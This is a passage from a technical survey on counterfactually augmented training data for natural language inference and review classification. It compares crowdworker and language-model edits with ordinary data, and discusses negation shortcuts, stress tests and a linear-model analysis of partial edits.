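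Human checking covers more examples if it happens before the set is expanded. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) describes a test set built this way. The researchers reversed the polarity of hypotheses to turn "yes" pairs into "no" pairs, then read every new sentence and removed the unnatural ones. This left 1,041 pairs, including those they had not reversed. GPT-5.1 then replaced only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, which expanded the set to 7,763 pairs without changing the logical structure. The same approach would suit training data, provided the reviewers also check the labels, because the expansion copies any mistake they miss up to 15 times.

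## Counterfactual edits compared with ordinary data of the same size

Even if every label is right, edited examples may not be worth making. People who can edit and check thousands of examples could also write new ones, so a fair test compares the edits with ordinary data of the same size. Researchers have made this comparison with hand-edited inference pairs. Few of the edits involved negation, but training on them still changed how models handled it.

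### Pairs edited by crowdworkers

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowdworkers to edit 2,500 pairs from SNLI so that a different label became correct, with as few changes as possible. Workers edited only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in another. Each original pair could therefore produce four edited pairs, one for each combination of edited sentence and new label.

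One premise, "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", contradicts the hypothesis "The man has no glasses". Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the label entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral.

Three other workers checked each label, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9 per cent of the data. The final training set contained about 1,700 seed pairs and 6,664 edited pairs.

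Researchers hoped counterfactual edits would break spurious correlations. If each edit changes the label by changing only the relevant words, the irrelevant words appear with several labels and stop predicting any of them. A model trained on such data should do better on texts from other sources, where the old correlations may not hold.

The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on about 8,300 pairs of either kind.

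| Training data | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Pairs with an edited premise | Pairs with an edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Seed and edited pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

With the edited data, BERT gained 20 points on pairs with an edited premise but lost more than four on ordinary ones. The gain is weak evidence of improvement on other texts, because the test edits came from the same project and followed the same instructions.

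Kaushik and colleagues did run out-of-domain tests for a different task, judging whether a review is favourable, and found that edits helped more than the same amount of ordinary data. They compared BERT trained on 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, with BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary ones. On Amazon product reviews, accuracy was 85.1 per cent with the edits and 80.0 per cent without them. On Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, it was about four points higher with the edits.

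### No advantage on unfamiliar inference pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing out-of-domain test for natural language inference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on three training sets: the 8,300 seed and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 seeds alone. They then tested each model on MNLI, which has more varied texts than SNLI.

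The edited set gave better results than the seeds alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs.

One possible reason is that edited pairs contain less variety. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in each set:

| Training set | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| 8,300 seed and edited pairs | 4,800 | 42,500 |
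| 1,700 seeds alone | 3,500 | 21,500 |

The edits roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500, or about three new sequences per edited pair. Ordinary pairs would have added nearly six each. This difference is expected because a minimal edit repeats most of its seed.

The counts fit the results but don't prove that variety was the cause. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) provides some further support, though it again tested sentiment classification rather than inference. Generated rewrites of reviews, with larger changes and more varied language, worked better as training data in some settings than minimal edits made by hand.

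### "And false is not true"

Huang and colleagues also used diagnostic tests. On most of them, models trained on the edited data did about as well as models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On a test of negation, however, models trained on the seeds plus 6,600 edited pairs did worse than those trained on the ordinary data or on the seeds alone.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They had examined 100 errors by a strong inference model and attributed 13 per cent of them to words such as "no" and "not", which led the model to answer "contradiction". To test this weakness on a large scale, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development data. One hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true."

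The added phrase *T* is always true, so "*h* and *T*" is true in exactly the same cases as the original hypothesis *h*, and the correct label stays the same. But a model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction may change its answer.

A low score on this test does not by itself show that the model associates "not" with contradiction. The average accuracy of the six models that Naik and colleagues tested fell from about 70 to 47 per cent. It still fell to about 53 per cent when they added "and true is true", which contains no negation, so most of the drop came from adding an odd phrase. With the "not" added, the models also gave more wrong answers of "neutral", rather than of "contradiction" as that association would predict.

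Those models were older and weaker than RoBERTa, so they may have failed for different reasons. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, but did not check this.

Training on the test phrase is not a good remedy. Naik and colleagues added the phrase to a copy of every training example and retrained one of their simpler models. Its accuracy on the stress test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 per cent, close to its normal level. But accuracy was only 49.0 per cent when they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", because the model had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

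### More contradictions with "no"

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the association between negation and contradiction to shortcuts used by the workers who wrote the original data. The workers had to write three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, and adding a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Using only the hypotheses, a simple classifier labelled 67 per cent of SNLI correctly, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label.

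The workers who edited the pairs for Kaushik and colleagues used the same shortcut. "No" was among the ten words they inserted most often when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction, but not when making any other change of label.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Most of these pairs were contradictions in the seed data, and the share was even higher among the edited pairs. The edits had therefore strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, one of the spurious correlations they were supposed to break.

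Joshi and He then compared RoBERTa models trained on edited data with models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. On the stress test, accuracy was 57.5 per cent with ordinary data and 49.6 per cent with edited data. On natural MNLI pairs that had a negation word in the hypothesis but were not contradictions, it was 63.3 per cent with ordinary data and 55.7 per cent with edited data.

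The natural pairs are better evidence because nobody added an odd phrase to them. But they include only cases where "contradiction" is the wrong answer, so a model that never gave that answer would have an advantage. They can't show whether the edits helped with negations that do contradict the premise. RoBERTa also lost nearly four points on MNLI as a whole when Joshi and He trained it on edited data, so perhaps half of the drop on the negated pairs was unrelated to negation.

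These results show the risk of unplanned edits, but they don't settle whether training with negated examples works. The workers could change the label however they liked, and most replaced or inserted other words. Joshi and He classified only 200 of about 6,900 examples, or 3 per cent, as changes to a negation. Someone who adds negated examples on purpose can balance them across the labels, as Noghabaei's rule does when applied in full.

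### Editing the premise instead

One way to balance the labels is to keep a negated hypothesis and change the premise. The hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts the premise "A boy is in a large pool" but is entailed by "The pool is empty". If both pairs are in the training data, the word "nobody" no longer reveals the label.

Half of Kaushik and colleagues' edits worked like this, and they weakened the clues in the hypotheses overall. A small network that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2 per cent on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0 per cent after training on the seed and edited pairs. But the workers also wrote new hypotheses containing "no". Each of these appeared with only one premise and one label, so it had no counterpart with a different label to balance it.

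Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first searched SNLI for two-word phrases closely tied to one label. "Nobody is" had the strongest tie to contradiction, occurring 1,784 times, always with that label. He then had GPT-5 mini edit only the premises of pairs containing such phrases so that a different label became correct, and kept an edit only if every language model used as a judge approved it. In the resulting test set, each of the top phrases appeared with its usual label only half the time.

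He fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on about 14,600 edited pairs, their originals and an equal number of ordinary pairs, drawing new ordinary pairs for each pass to prevent forgetting. The model then labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly in 81.0 per cent of cases, up from 63.5 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by one point to 88.4 per cent.

The training and test edits came from the same process, so the 81.0 per cent may overstate how well the model handles other edits. The phrases covered many things besides negation, such as "is sleeping" and "a cat". Still, keeping the hypothesis fixed removes the association by design, whereas whether free editing removes it depends on the workers' habits.

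Changing the writing task can also weaken the association between negation and contradiction. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had annotators write hypotheses in several ways. When annotators started from an empty box, 231 of their 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. When they started from an editable copy of the premise, neither "never" nor "no" was among the words most closely tied to a label, but "refused" was, with 13 of its 15 uses in contradictions. Less obvious negation cues can therefore replace the usual ones.

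Editing the premises did not make the data more useful for training. RoBERTa scored 81.5 per cent on MNLI after training on 8,500 pairs that annotators had written from scratch, and 79.8 per cent after training on the same number of pairs made by editing the premise. After further training on eight other language tasks, its average scores were 72.2 and 69.6 respectively. Evidently, removing a spurious correlation can still lower scores overall if the new data is worse in other ways.

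### Small training sets and stronger models

Joshi and He trained models on increasing numbers of edited or ordinary SNLI pairs and tested them on MNLI. Edited data gave better results than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, results with edited data levelled off, while those with ordinary data kept improving. On yes-or-no questions, edited data was about as good as ordinary data at around 1,000 examples, and adding more edits worsened results on another dataset.

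One proposed explanation is that a larger set of ordinary examples brings in new kinds of clues to the label, while edits tend to repeat the same few. A model trained on one kind of edit may also do worse on others.

The limit of 2,000 examples comes from one collection of edits, so it should not be taken as a general rule. But it may help explain why the negated tweets were so useful for finding drug side effects. Scaboro and colleagues started with only 1,624 training tweets, and all their edits addressed a specific error the models were making.

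The effect of edited data also depended on pre-training. BERT scored 60.2 per cent on MNLI with edited data and 59.7 per cent with ordinary data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on far more text, scored 70.0 per cent with edited data and 73.8 per cent with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the rare but informative examples in ordinary data, so edits help it less.

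Huang and colleagues had found no such loss for RoBERTa on MNLI, but no gain either. The two groups used different training settings, which could account for a few points. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, but if the explanation is right, edits like these would help today's much larger models even less.

### What an edit costs

Edits could still be worthwhile if they are cheaper than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) tested this in *More Bang for Your Buck* with yes-or-no questions about short passages. Workers changed a few words in each question, usually to reverse the answer, and turned about 4,000 seed questions into 17,000.

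The comparison depends on the cost ratio *r*, the price of an edited question divided by the price of a new one. A group of *c* questions, made up of one seed and its edits, costs as much as

1 + (*c* − 1) × *r*

new questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per question and assumed that a new one would cost $0.60, so *r* was about one third. A group of four then costs as much as two new questions, and a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 questions in groups of four.

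At that ratio, they estimated that RoBERTa would do about 10 per cent better on questions edited by experts and 5 per cent better on questions from another collection. Edits were better value as long as each cost no more than about 60 per cent as much as a new question. When the two cost the same, edits brought no clear gain, which agrees with the results for inference pairs.

For inference pairs, editing existing text may not save anything over writing new examples. Bowman and colleagues' annotators took three to four minutes per premise whether they wrote the hypotheses from scratch or edited existing text. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 for each check, so each edit cost more than Khashabi and colleagues assumed a new question would. Huang and colleagues see "no obvious value" in paying crowdworkers for edits to use as training data if editing takes as long as writing.

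Language models have since made edits much cheaper, but their edits are not always good enough. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had three open models edit inference pairs and sentences about various topics to change a BERT classifier's predictions. In English, the edits succeeded for 87 to 92 per cent of the topic sentences but only 43 to 51 per cent of the inference pairs. The researchers conclude that imperfect edits limited the gains from training on them.

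*Macro* (2026) reports that one set of model-written edits lowered accuracy on two topic collections, by 0.8 and 2.2 per cent, even though they made the training set larger. Edits from a model trained to write better ones raised accuracy on both. The paper compared these results only with training on the original data, so it doesn't show whether adding the same number of new ordinary examples, which a language model can also write cheaply, would have helped more.

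## Why training on one kind of edit can weaken a model on another

Joshi and He think that edited pairs stopped helping beyond about 2,000 examples because the crowdworkers made too few kinds of edit. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" creates a contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis then appears once with each label, so a model that learned only from these two pairs would rely on the verb alone. It would miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something". A model trained on ordinary pairs might have learned to check the number of children as well.

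### Features that determine the label and features that accompany it

To make the argument precise, Joshi and He used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a text by a weight and adds up the results. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two groups of features:

- True features go with the label in every source of text. Their average is *y* × *t*, where *t* is a list of numbers, one for each feature.
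- Accompanying features go with the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. Their average is *y* × *s*.

Individual texts vary around these averages with a variance of 1. The squared lengths |*t*|² and |*s*|² (the sums of the squared entries) are both 1, so the two groups predict the label equally well in the training data.

Training finds the weights that minimise the squared difference between the model's output and *y*. Without edits, the weights are *t*/3 for the true features and *s*/3 for the accompanying ones, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. An ideal model would give the accompanying features no weight.

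A complete edit moves all the true features from *y* × *t* to −*y* × *t*, the average for the opposite label, and leaves the accompanying features unchanged. If the training set contains one edited copy of every original, the accompanying features average zero for both labels. Training then gives them no weight, which is what people hoped counterfactual examples would achieve.

Now suppose the edits change only some of the true features. Let *t*₁ be the part of *t* that belongs to the edited features, *t*₂ the rest, and *a* the squared length of *t*₁. The unedited true features stay the same when the label changes, as the accompanying features do, so they lose their weight too.

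| Training data | Edited true features | Other true features | Accompanying features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | *t*₁/3 | *t*₂/3 | *s*/3 |
| Edits to all true features | *t*/2 | (none left) | 0 |
| Edits to some true features | *t*₁/(1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 |

The extreme case is a data set in which workers change the label of every entailed pair by adding "not". "The children are eating" becomes "The children are not eating", and "A dog is running" becomes "A dog is not running". "Children", "eating" and "dog" occur equally often with both labels, while "not" occurs with only one. A model can label all of the training pairs correctly by looking for "not". A model that does this will accept "The children are drinking" as entailed, because the sentence doesn't contain "not".

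*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) had already used a similar linear model to try to explain why edits help at all. The model predicts that noise in the true features should lower accuracy on every source of text, while noise in the other features should do relatively little harm on new sources. According to Joshi and He's summary of experiments on real text, noise in the words that people had edited did more harm than noise elsewhere. This suggests that the edited words are true features, though they may not be the only ones.

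### When partial editing is worse than none

Joshi and He measured a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's output, on new texts where the accompanying features have nothing to do with the label. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With partial edits, they calculated it as

½ + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*

This is larger than 1/6 when *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.768. By this formula, partial editing is worse than no editing unless the edited features make up more than about three quarters of the squared length of *t*.

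The proof contains a mistake, however. It sets the covariance between the edited and unedited true features in the new texts to zero, but both depend on the label, so they rise and fall together. Including the missing term changes the error to

½ − *a*/(1 + *a*)

and lowers the cut-off to 0.5.

| *a* | Error with no edits | Error with partial edits, published formula | Error with partial edits, corrected |
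|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.431 | 0.269 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

At *a* = 0.6, partial editing helps, but the published formula implies that it does harm. The general conclusion still holds, because edits that change only a small part of the true features do more harm than good.

In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed the same situation with a different kind of linear classifier and compared the direction of its weights with the ideal direction. With the same squared lengths, their formula also gives a cut-off of 0.5. They call the loss of the unedited features "myopia".

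The cut-off also depends on how misleading the original data is. If the accompanying features have a squared length of |*s*|² instead of 1, both approaches give a cut-off of 1/(1 + |*s*|²). When |*s*|² is 4, partial edits help as long as *a* is above 0.2. When it is 0.25, *a* has to be above 0.8. A narrow set of edits is therefore more likely to help when a spurious correlation dominates the original data.

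Fan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why edits have worked better for judging reviews than for inference. In most reviews, a few opinion words determine whether the review is favourable, so an edit is likely to change most of the true features. But an inference label can depend on any detail in either sentence.

Nobody can measure *a* for real sentences, so the cut-off doesn't directly help someone prepare a training set. The linear model also describes negation poorly. It gives "not" a fixed weight that always pushes towards the same label, whereas in real sentences "not" reverses the effect of the words in its scope. A model like RoBERTa can learn such interactions, so it needn't lose the unedited features as completely as the linear model does.

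### Training on one kind and testing on another

To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the crowdworkers' edits into kinds, such as changing a negation, replacing single words, replacing short phrases or only inserting words. They trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time and tested it on all of them. The test sets included both the seed examples and the edited ones.

Joshi and He's first data set was BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions that Khashabi and colleagues had edited. Training on edited questions alone gave results no better than guessing, so each training set had 9,427 questions, of which 683 came from one kind of edit and the rest were ordinary. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets and the number of test questions in the column headings.

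| Edits in training | Negation (268) | Word replacement (314) | Phrase replacement (332) | Quantifier (80) | Insertion (118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.61 (2.65) | 65.79 (2.11) | 68.97 (1.83) | 61.00 (1.65) | 57.11 (0.67) |
| Negation | 72.91 (2.31) | 63.18 (1.46) | 66.74 (2.22) | 61.75 (2.44) | 65.42 (1.45) |
| Word replacement | 64.32 (2.18) | 77.38 (1.04) | 80.78 (1.46) | 70.75 (2.03) | 66.77 (1.35) |
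| Phrase replacement | 64.92 (1.56) | 72.29 (0.72) | 75.60 (2.11) | 70.00 (2.85) | 64.91 (2.31) |

Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation edits by ten points, or about 28 of the 268 questions. Accuracy on replaced words fell by 2.6 points, but that is only about eight of 314 questions and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that training on negation did not help the model with replaced words or phrases. Training on replaced words, however, helped a lot with replaced phrases and quantifiers.

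Training on negation edits also raised accuracy on insertions, from 57.11 to 65.42 per cent. The other two kinds of edit raised it by about as much, so the gain probably doesn't depend on "not" being an insertion. A model that ignored small changes would give the same answer to a question and its edited version, so it would get about half of them right when the edit reverses the answer. RoBERTa's 57 per cent was not far above that. Training on any kind of edit may have taught it that small changes can alter the answer.

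The other data set, the edited SNLI pairs, had too few negation edits to train on, so it shows only how training on other kinds of edits affects performance on negation. Each training set had 700 seed pairs and 700 edited pairs, and the comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Edits in training | Negation (80) | Insertion (376) | Word replacement (406) | Phrase replacement (640) | Quantifier (206) | Deletion (250) |
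|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.25 (2.09) | 74.94 (1.05) | 75.16 (0.32) | 76.77 (0.74) | 74.36 (0.21) | 65.76 (2.34) |
| Insertion | 55.00 (4.10) | 79.30 (0.39) | 67.83 (3.96) | 70.53 (2.19) | 66.31 (3.10) | 69.75 (2.43) |
| Word replacement | 66.00 (2.99) | 68.61 (5.26) | 79.70 (2.07) | 71.46 (3.07) | 69.90 (3.83) | 61.76 (5.27) |
| Phrase replacement | 66.75 (1.69) | 76.43 (1.05) | 77.14 (2.12) | 75.31 (1.10) | 71.26 (0.36) | 70.16 (1.09) |

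The harm looks much worse here. Training on insertions left accuracy on negation edits 14 points lower than training on ordinary pairs did. The test had only 80 pairs, so the difference is about 11 answers.

Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five other samples of training data, and most of the harm disappeared. On average, models trained on word or phrase replacements were more accurate on every kind of edit than those trained on ordinary pairs. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy on negation edits, though by less, from 66.75 to 57.75 per cent, and lowered accuracy on replaced words by four points. The SNLI evidence that training on one kind of edit can reduce accuracy on another therefore comes mainly from insertions.

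Training on insertions may weaken a model on negation by teaching it to answer "neutral" whenever a hypothesis has an added word. Joshi and He's example of an insertion adds "tall" to a sentence about a man digging, which makes the correct label neutral if the premise doesn't mention his height. After hundreds of such pairs, a model could also answer "neutral" when the added word is "not", which is often wrong. Accuracy for each label would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

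A larger share of ordinary data removed the problem. When insertions made up a tenth of 7,000 training pairs, accuracy on negation edits was 77.25 per cent, the same as after training with no edits. The linear model predicts something like this. If half the examples are edited copies, the link between the unedited features and the label cancels out completely, but if a tenth are, 80 per cent of the link remains (0.9 − 0.1). However, the benefit of training on insertions also shrank, to a gain of less than one point in accuracy on insertions.

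### More kinds of edit at the same size

If narrow edits are the problem, a training set of the same size with more kinds of edit should work better. Joshi and He tested this by starting with insertions alone and adding one kind of edit at a time, always with 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, the out-of-domain test, rose as they added more kinds. Edited data that included every kind gave better results than the same number of ordinary pairs.

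The experiment began with insertions, the kind of edit that had transferred worst to negation. Each added kind of edit replaced some of the insertions, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer insertions rather than more variety. Starting with phrase replacements would have been a harder test.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) similarly found that sexism and hate speech detectors showed less unintended bias when trained on a diverse set of edits, some aimed at the concept itself and some not.

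### The same effect in a newer model

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, on judging whether evidence supports a claim that contains a number. The model's performance differed clearly between kinds of edit. Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in six ways, including inverting them, replacing them with random values, hiding them behind "#" signs and turning them into ranges. They call inverting a number "negation", though it doesn't involve adding "not".

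Some edits made a true claim false, and others kept it true, such as replacing the right value with a range that contains it. The table gives the percentage of claims the model judged correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training | False: wrong value after "about" | False: inverted number | False: hidden number | True: correct range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.05 | 27.27 | 8.87 | 85.29 |
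| Unedited claims only | 8.63 | 7.69 | 5.56 | 95.26 |
| Plus inverted numbers | 46.04 | 98.08 | 17.13 | 81.58 |
| Plus random numbers | 95.68 | 26.92 | 58.80 | 18.42 |
| Plus all six kinds | 95.68 | 98.08 | 100.00 | 93.16 |

After training on any one kind of edit, the model was at least 96 per cent accurate on false claims of that kind but did badly on at least one other kind. Training on inverted numbers seems to have cut accuracy on wrong values after "about" from 85 to 46 per cent, but training on unedited claims alone cut it to 9 per cent, because the model learned to confirm almost any claim that resembled the evidence. No single kind of edit made the model worse at spotting false claims of another kind than training on unedited claims alone did.

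Training on random numbers made the model worse at recognising true claims. It accepted only 18 per cent of correct ranges, compared with 95 per cent after training on unedited claims. Every random number in the training data made its claim false, so the model evidently became too likely to reject any number that differed from the evidence. Training on all six kinds of edit mostly fixed this, since some of the added claims were reworded but still true.

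Aarnes and Setty also left one kind of edit out of training at a time. The model trained without "about" claims still caught 98 per cent of the false "about" claims. Without inverted numbers in training, it caught 67 per cent of the claims with inverted numbers, and without hidden numbers, it caught only 13 per cent of the claims with hidden numbers. The effect of leaving out a kind therefore depends on how closely the others resemble it. Each result comes from a single training run, and only 52 of the true test claims had an inverted version, but most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

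All of these edits changed the claim. When the evidence changed instead, the model trained on all six kinds was right 78.35 per cent of the time, compared with 90.96 per cent for the untrained model. In one case, the trained model judged that "$24.9 million" supported a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because the two amounts were close. Training on both claim edits and evidence edits raised accuracy to 98.25 per cent without lowering it on the original test. This is a reason to negate premises as well as hypotheses when adding negated inference pairs.

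### Using language models to add variety

Several groups have tried to get more variety or better quality from language models. The system that Howard and colleagues built for larger edits rewrites a sentence from a film review in three steps:

1. It picks out the things the sentence is about, such as "motorcycle" and "game", and leaves out the words that express an opinion.
2. It passes them to a version of GPT-2 trained only on reviews with the opposite opinion.
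3. A search procedure steers the new sentence towards including those words.

One version of the system rewrote "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" as "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence." An older program that swaps opinion words changed it to "The motorcycle is the good part in the game".

The paper properly controls for size, since every training set in the table has 8,173 sentences. In every row but the first, 2,203 of these are edits. The figures are RoBERTa's accuracy on other sources, averaged over 30 runs.

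| Edits in training | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.94 | 94.71 | 90.35 |
| Swapped opinion words | 77.62 | 94.23 | 90.98 |
| Rewrites that keep only the first word | 78.88 | 94.93 | 91.80 |
| Rewrites that keep a neutral opening | 78.72 | 94.76 | 91.87 |
| Edits by people | 80.30 | 94.52 | 91.87 |

The rewrites did better than ordinary data on all three sources, but by at most 1.5 points. Human edits did even better on Twitter.

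Variety probably does not explain these gains. The rewrites scored lower than the minimal edits on the paper's measure of diversity, which counts distinct two-word sequences. Howard and colleagues also checked 50 rewrites of each type and found that at most 46 per cent had clearly changed the opinion, counting ungrammatical ones as failures, so some of the rewrites must have had the wrong label. Letting the system move further from the original, by no longer requiring it to keep the subject matter, lowered accuracy on all the other sources.

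*SALAD* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write the counterfactual examples and also changed the training. The method makes a copy of each original with some unimportant words hidden. A contrastive loss, similar to the one for HedgeTriple, pulls the copy towards the original and pushes the counterfactual away. The table gives the average out-of-domain accuracy of RoBERTa-large after training on about 1,700 seed examples and any added examples.

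| Training | Reviews and tweets | Inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 85.64 | 73.62 |
| With edits by people | 88.93 | 71.60 |
| With GPT-4o-mini's edits | 89.59 | 68.78 |
| With random word changes that keep the label | 90.41 | 71.03 |
| Full SALAD method | 92.15 | 74.49 |

For inference, GPT-4o-mini's edits alone lowered accuracy by almost five points, and the full method was only slightly better than training on the seeds. GPT-4o-mini was prompted only to turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa, so none of the added pairs was meant to be neutral. That may have caused much of the loss, because neutral pairs have often been the difficult ones in negated inference data.

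On reviews and tweets, the full method gained 6.5 points. But random word changes that kept the label gained 4.8 points, more than GPT-4o-mini's edits did without the contrastive loss. Without a comparison with the same number of new ordinary examples, the results can't show how much of the gain came from changing the label and how much from having more text.

The same experiments included edits from *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), a system built to produce varied edits. It retrieves naturally occurring text, which a language model then uses to guide the edit. *CORE* reports better out-of-domain results than other methods, but in the tests for *SALAD*, training with its edits gave only about 63 per cent on MNLI, the lowest score of any method. Varied edits can evidently still be poor training data for a different model and training set.

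In *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed for better edits rather than more varied ones. Their method uses the inference model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on each word, to choose three phrases in the premise. A Qwen2.5 model replaces one phrase at a time to produce a chosen label, and the inference model scores the results. Further training on pairs of good and bad edits then teaches Qwen2.5 to prefer the good ones.

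Edits made with the larger Qwen2.5 model raised RoBERTa-large's F1 from 58.29 to 64.89 on a set of ambiguous SNLI pairs, and from 86.97 to 89.26 on the part of MNLI whose genres differ from the training texts. The MNLI test is easier than Joshi and He's, because RoBERTa had trained on nearly 400,000 other MNLI pairs. The comparison between methods also doesn't control for the amount of added data. On the ambiguous SNLI pairs, the method produced 16,403 usable edits and its competitors produced between 9,218 and 14,208, which may partly explain its better results.

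The linear model also suggests that editing the phrases a model already attends to most could teach it to ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues did find that too much emphasis on the edits was harmful. Giving each edit 60 per cent of the weight of an original example produced a gain of 6.6 points on the ambiguous pairs, while equal weight produced a gain of only 2.6 points.

The benefit of machine-made edits may also depend on how well the model already knows the language. In their multilingual experiments, Wang and colleagues tested inference models on counterfactual examples that people had checked or written. Adding model-written edits to the training data lowered robustness in English but improved it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is consistent with this explanation.

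### Changing the training instead of the edits

Fan and colleagues kept the crowdworkers' edits and tried to stop the model from discarding the features that the crowdworkers hadn't changed. In their linear analysis, blending the classifier trained on ordinary data with the one trained on edits produces a classifier closer to the ideal than either. If *a* = 0.5, each of the two original classifiers has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the ideal, and the best blend reaches 0.82.

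They approximated this in real models with two extra terms in the loss. One favours features that work equally well on the original and the edited examples. The other keeps the parts of a pair's vectors that don't affect the label close together. Adding these terms when training on the edited SNLI pairs raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI from 71.0 to 72.7 per cent, and BERT's from 63.5 to 64.7.

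Fan and colleagues print five hand-picked mistakes that suggest what a model can lose when it is trained on word-by-word edits. One favourable review describes a film as "so honest and keenly observed that it doesn't feel like one", meaning an issue movie. RoBERTa classified the review as favourable after training on ordinary reviews, unfavourable after training on edited ones, and favourable again when the extra terms were added. The word "doesn't" is part of the praise here, and training on edited opinion words had made the model worse at interpreting it.
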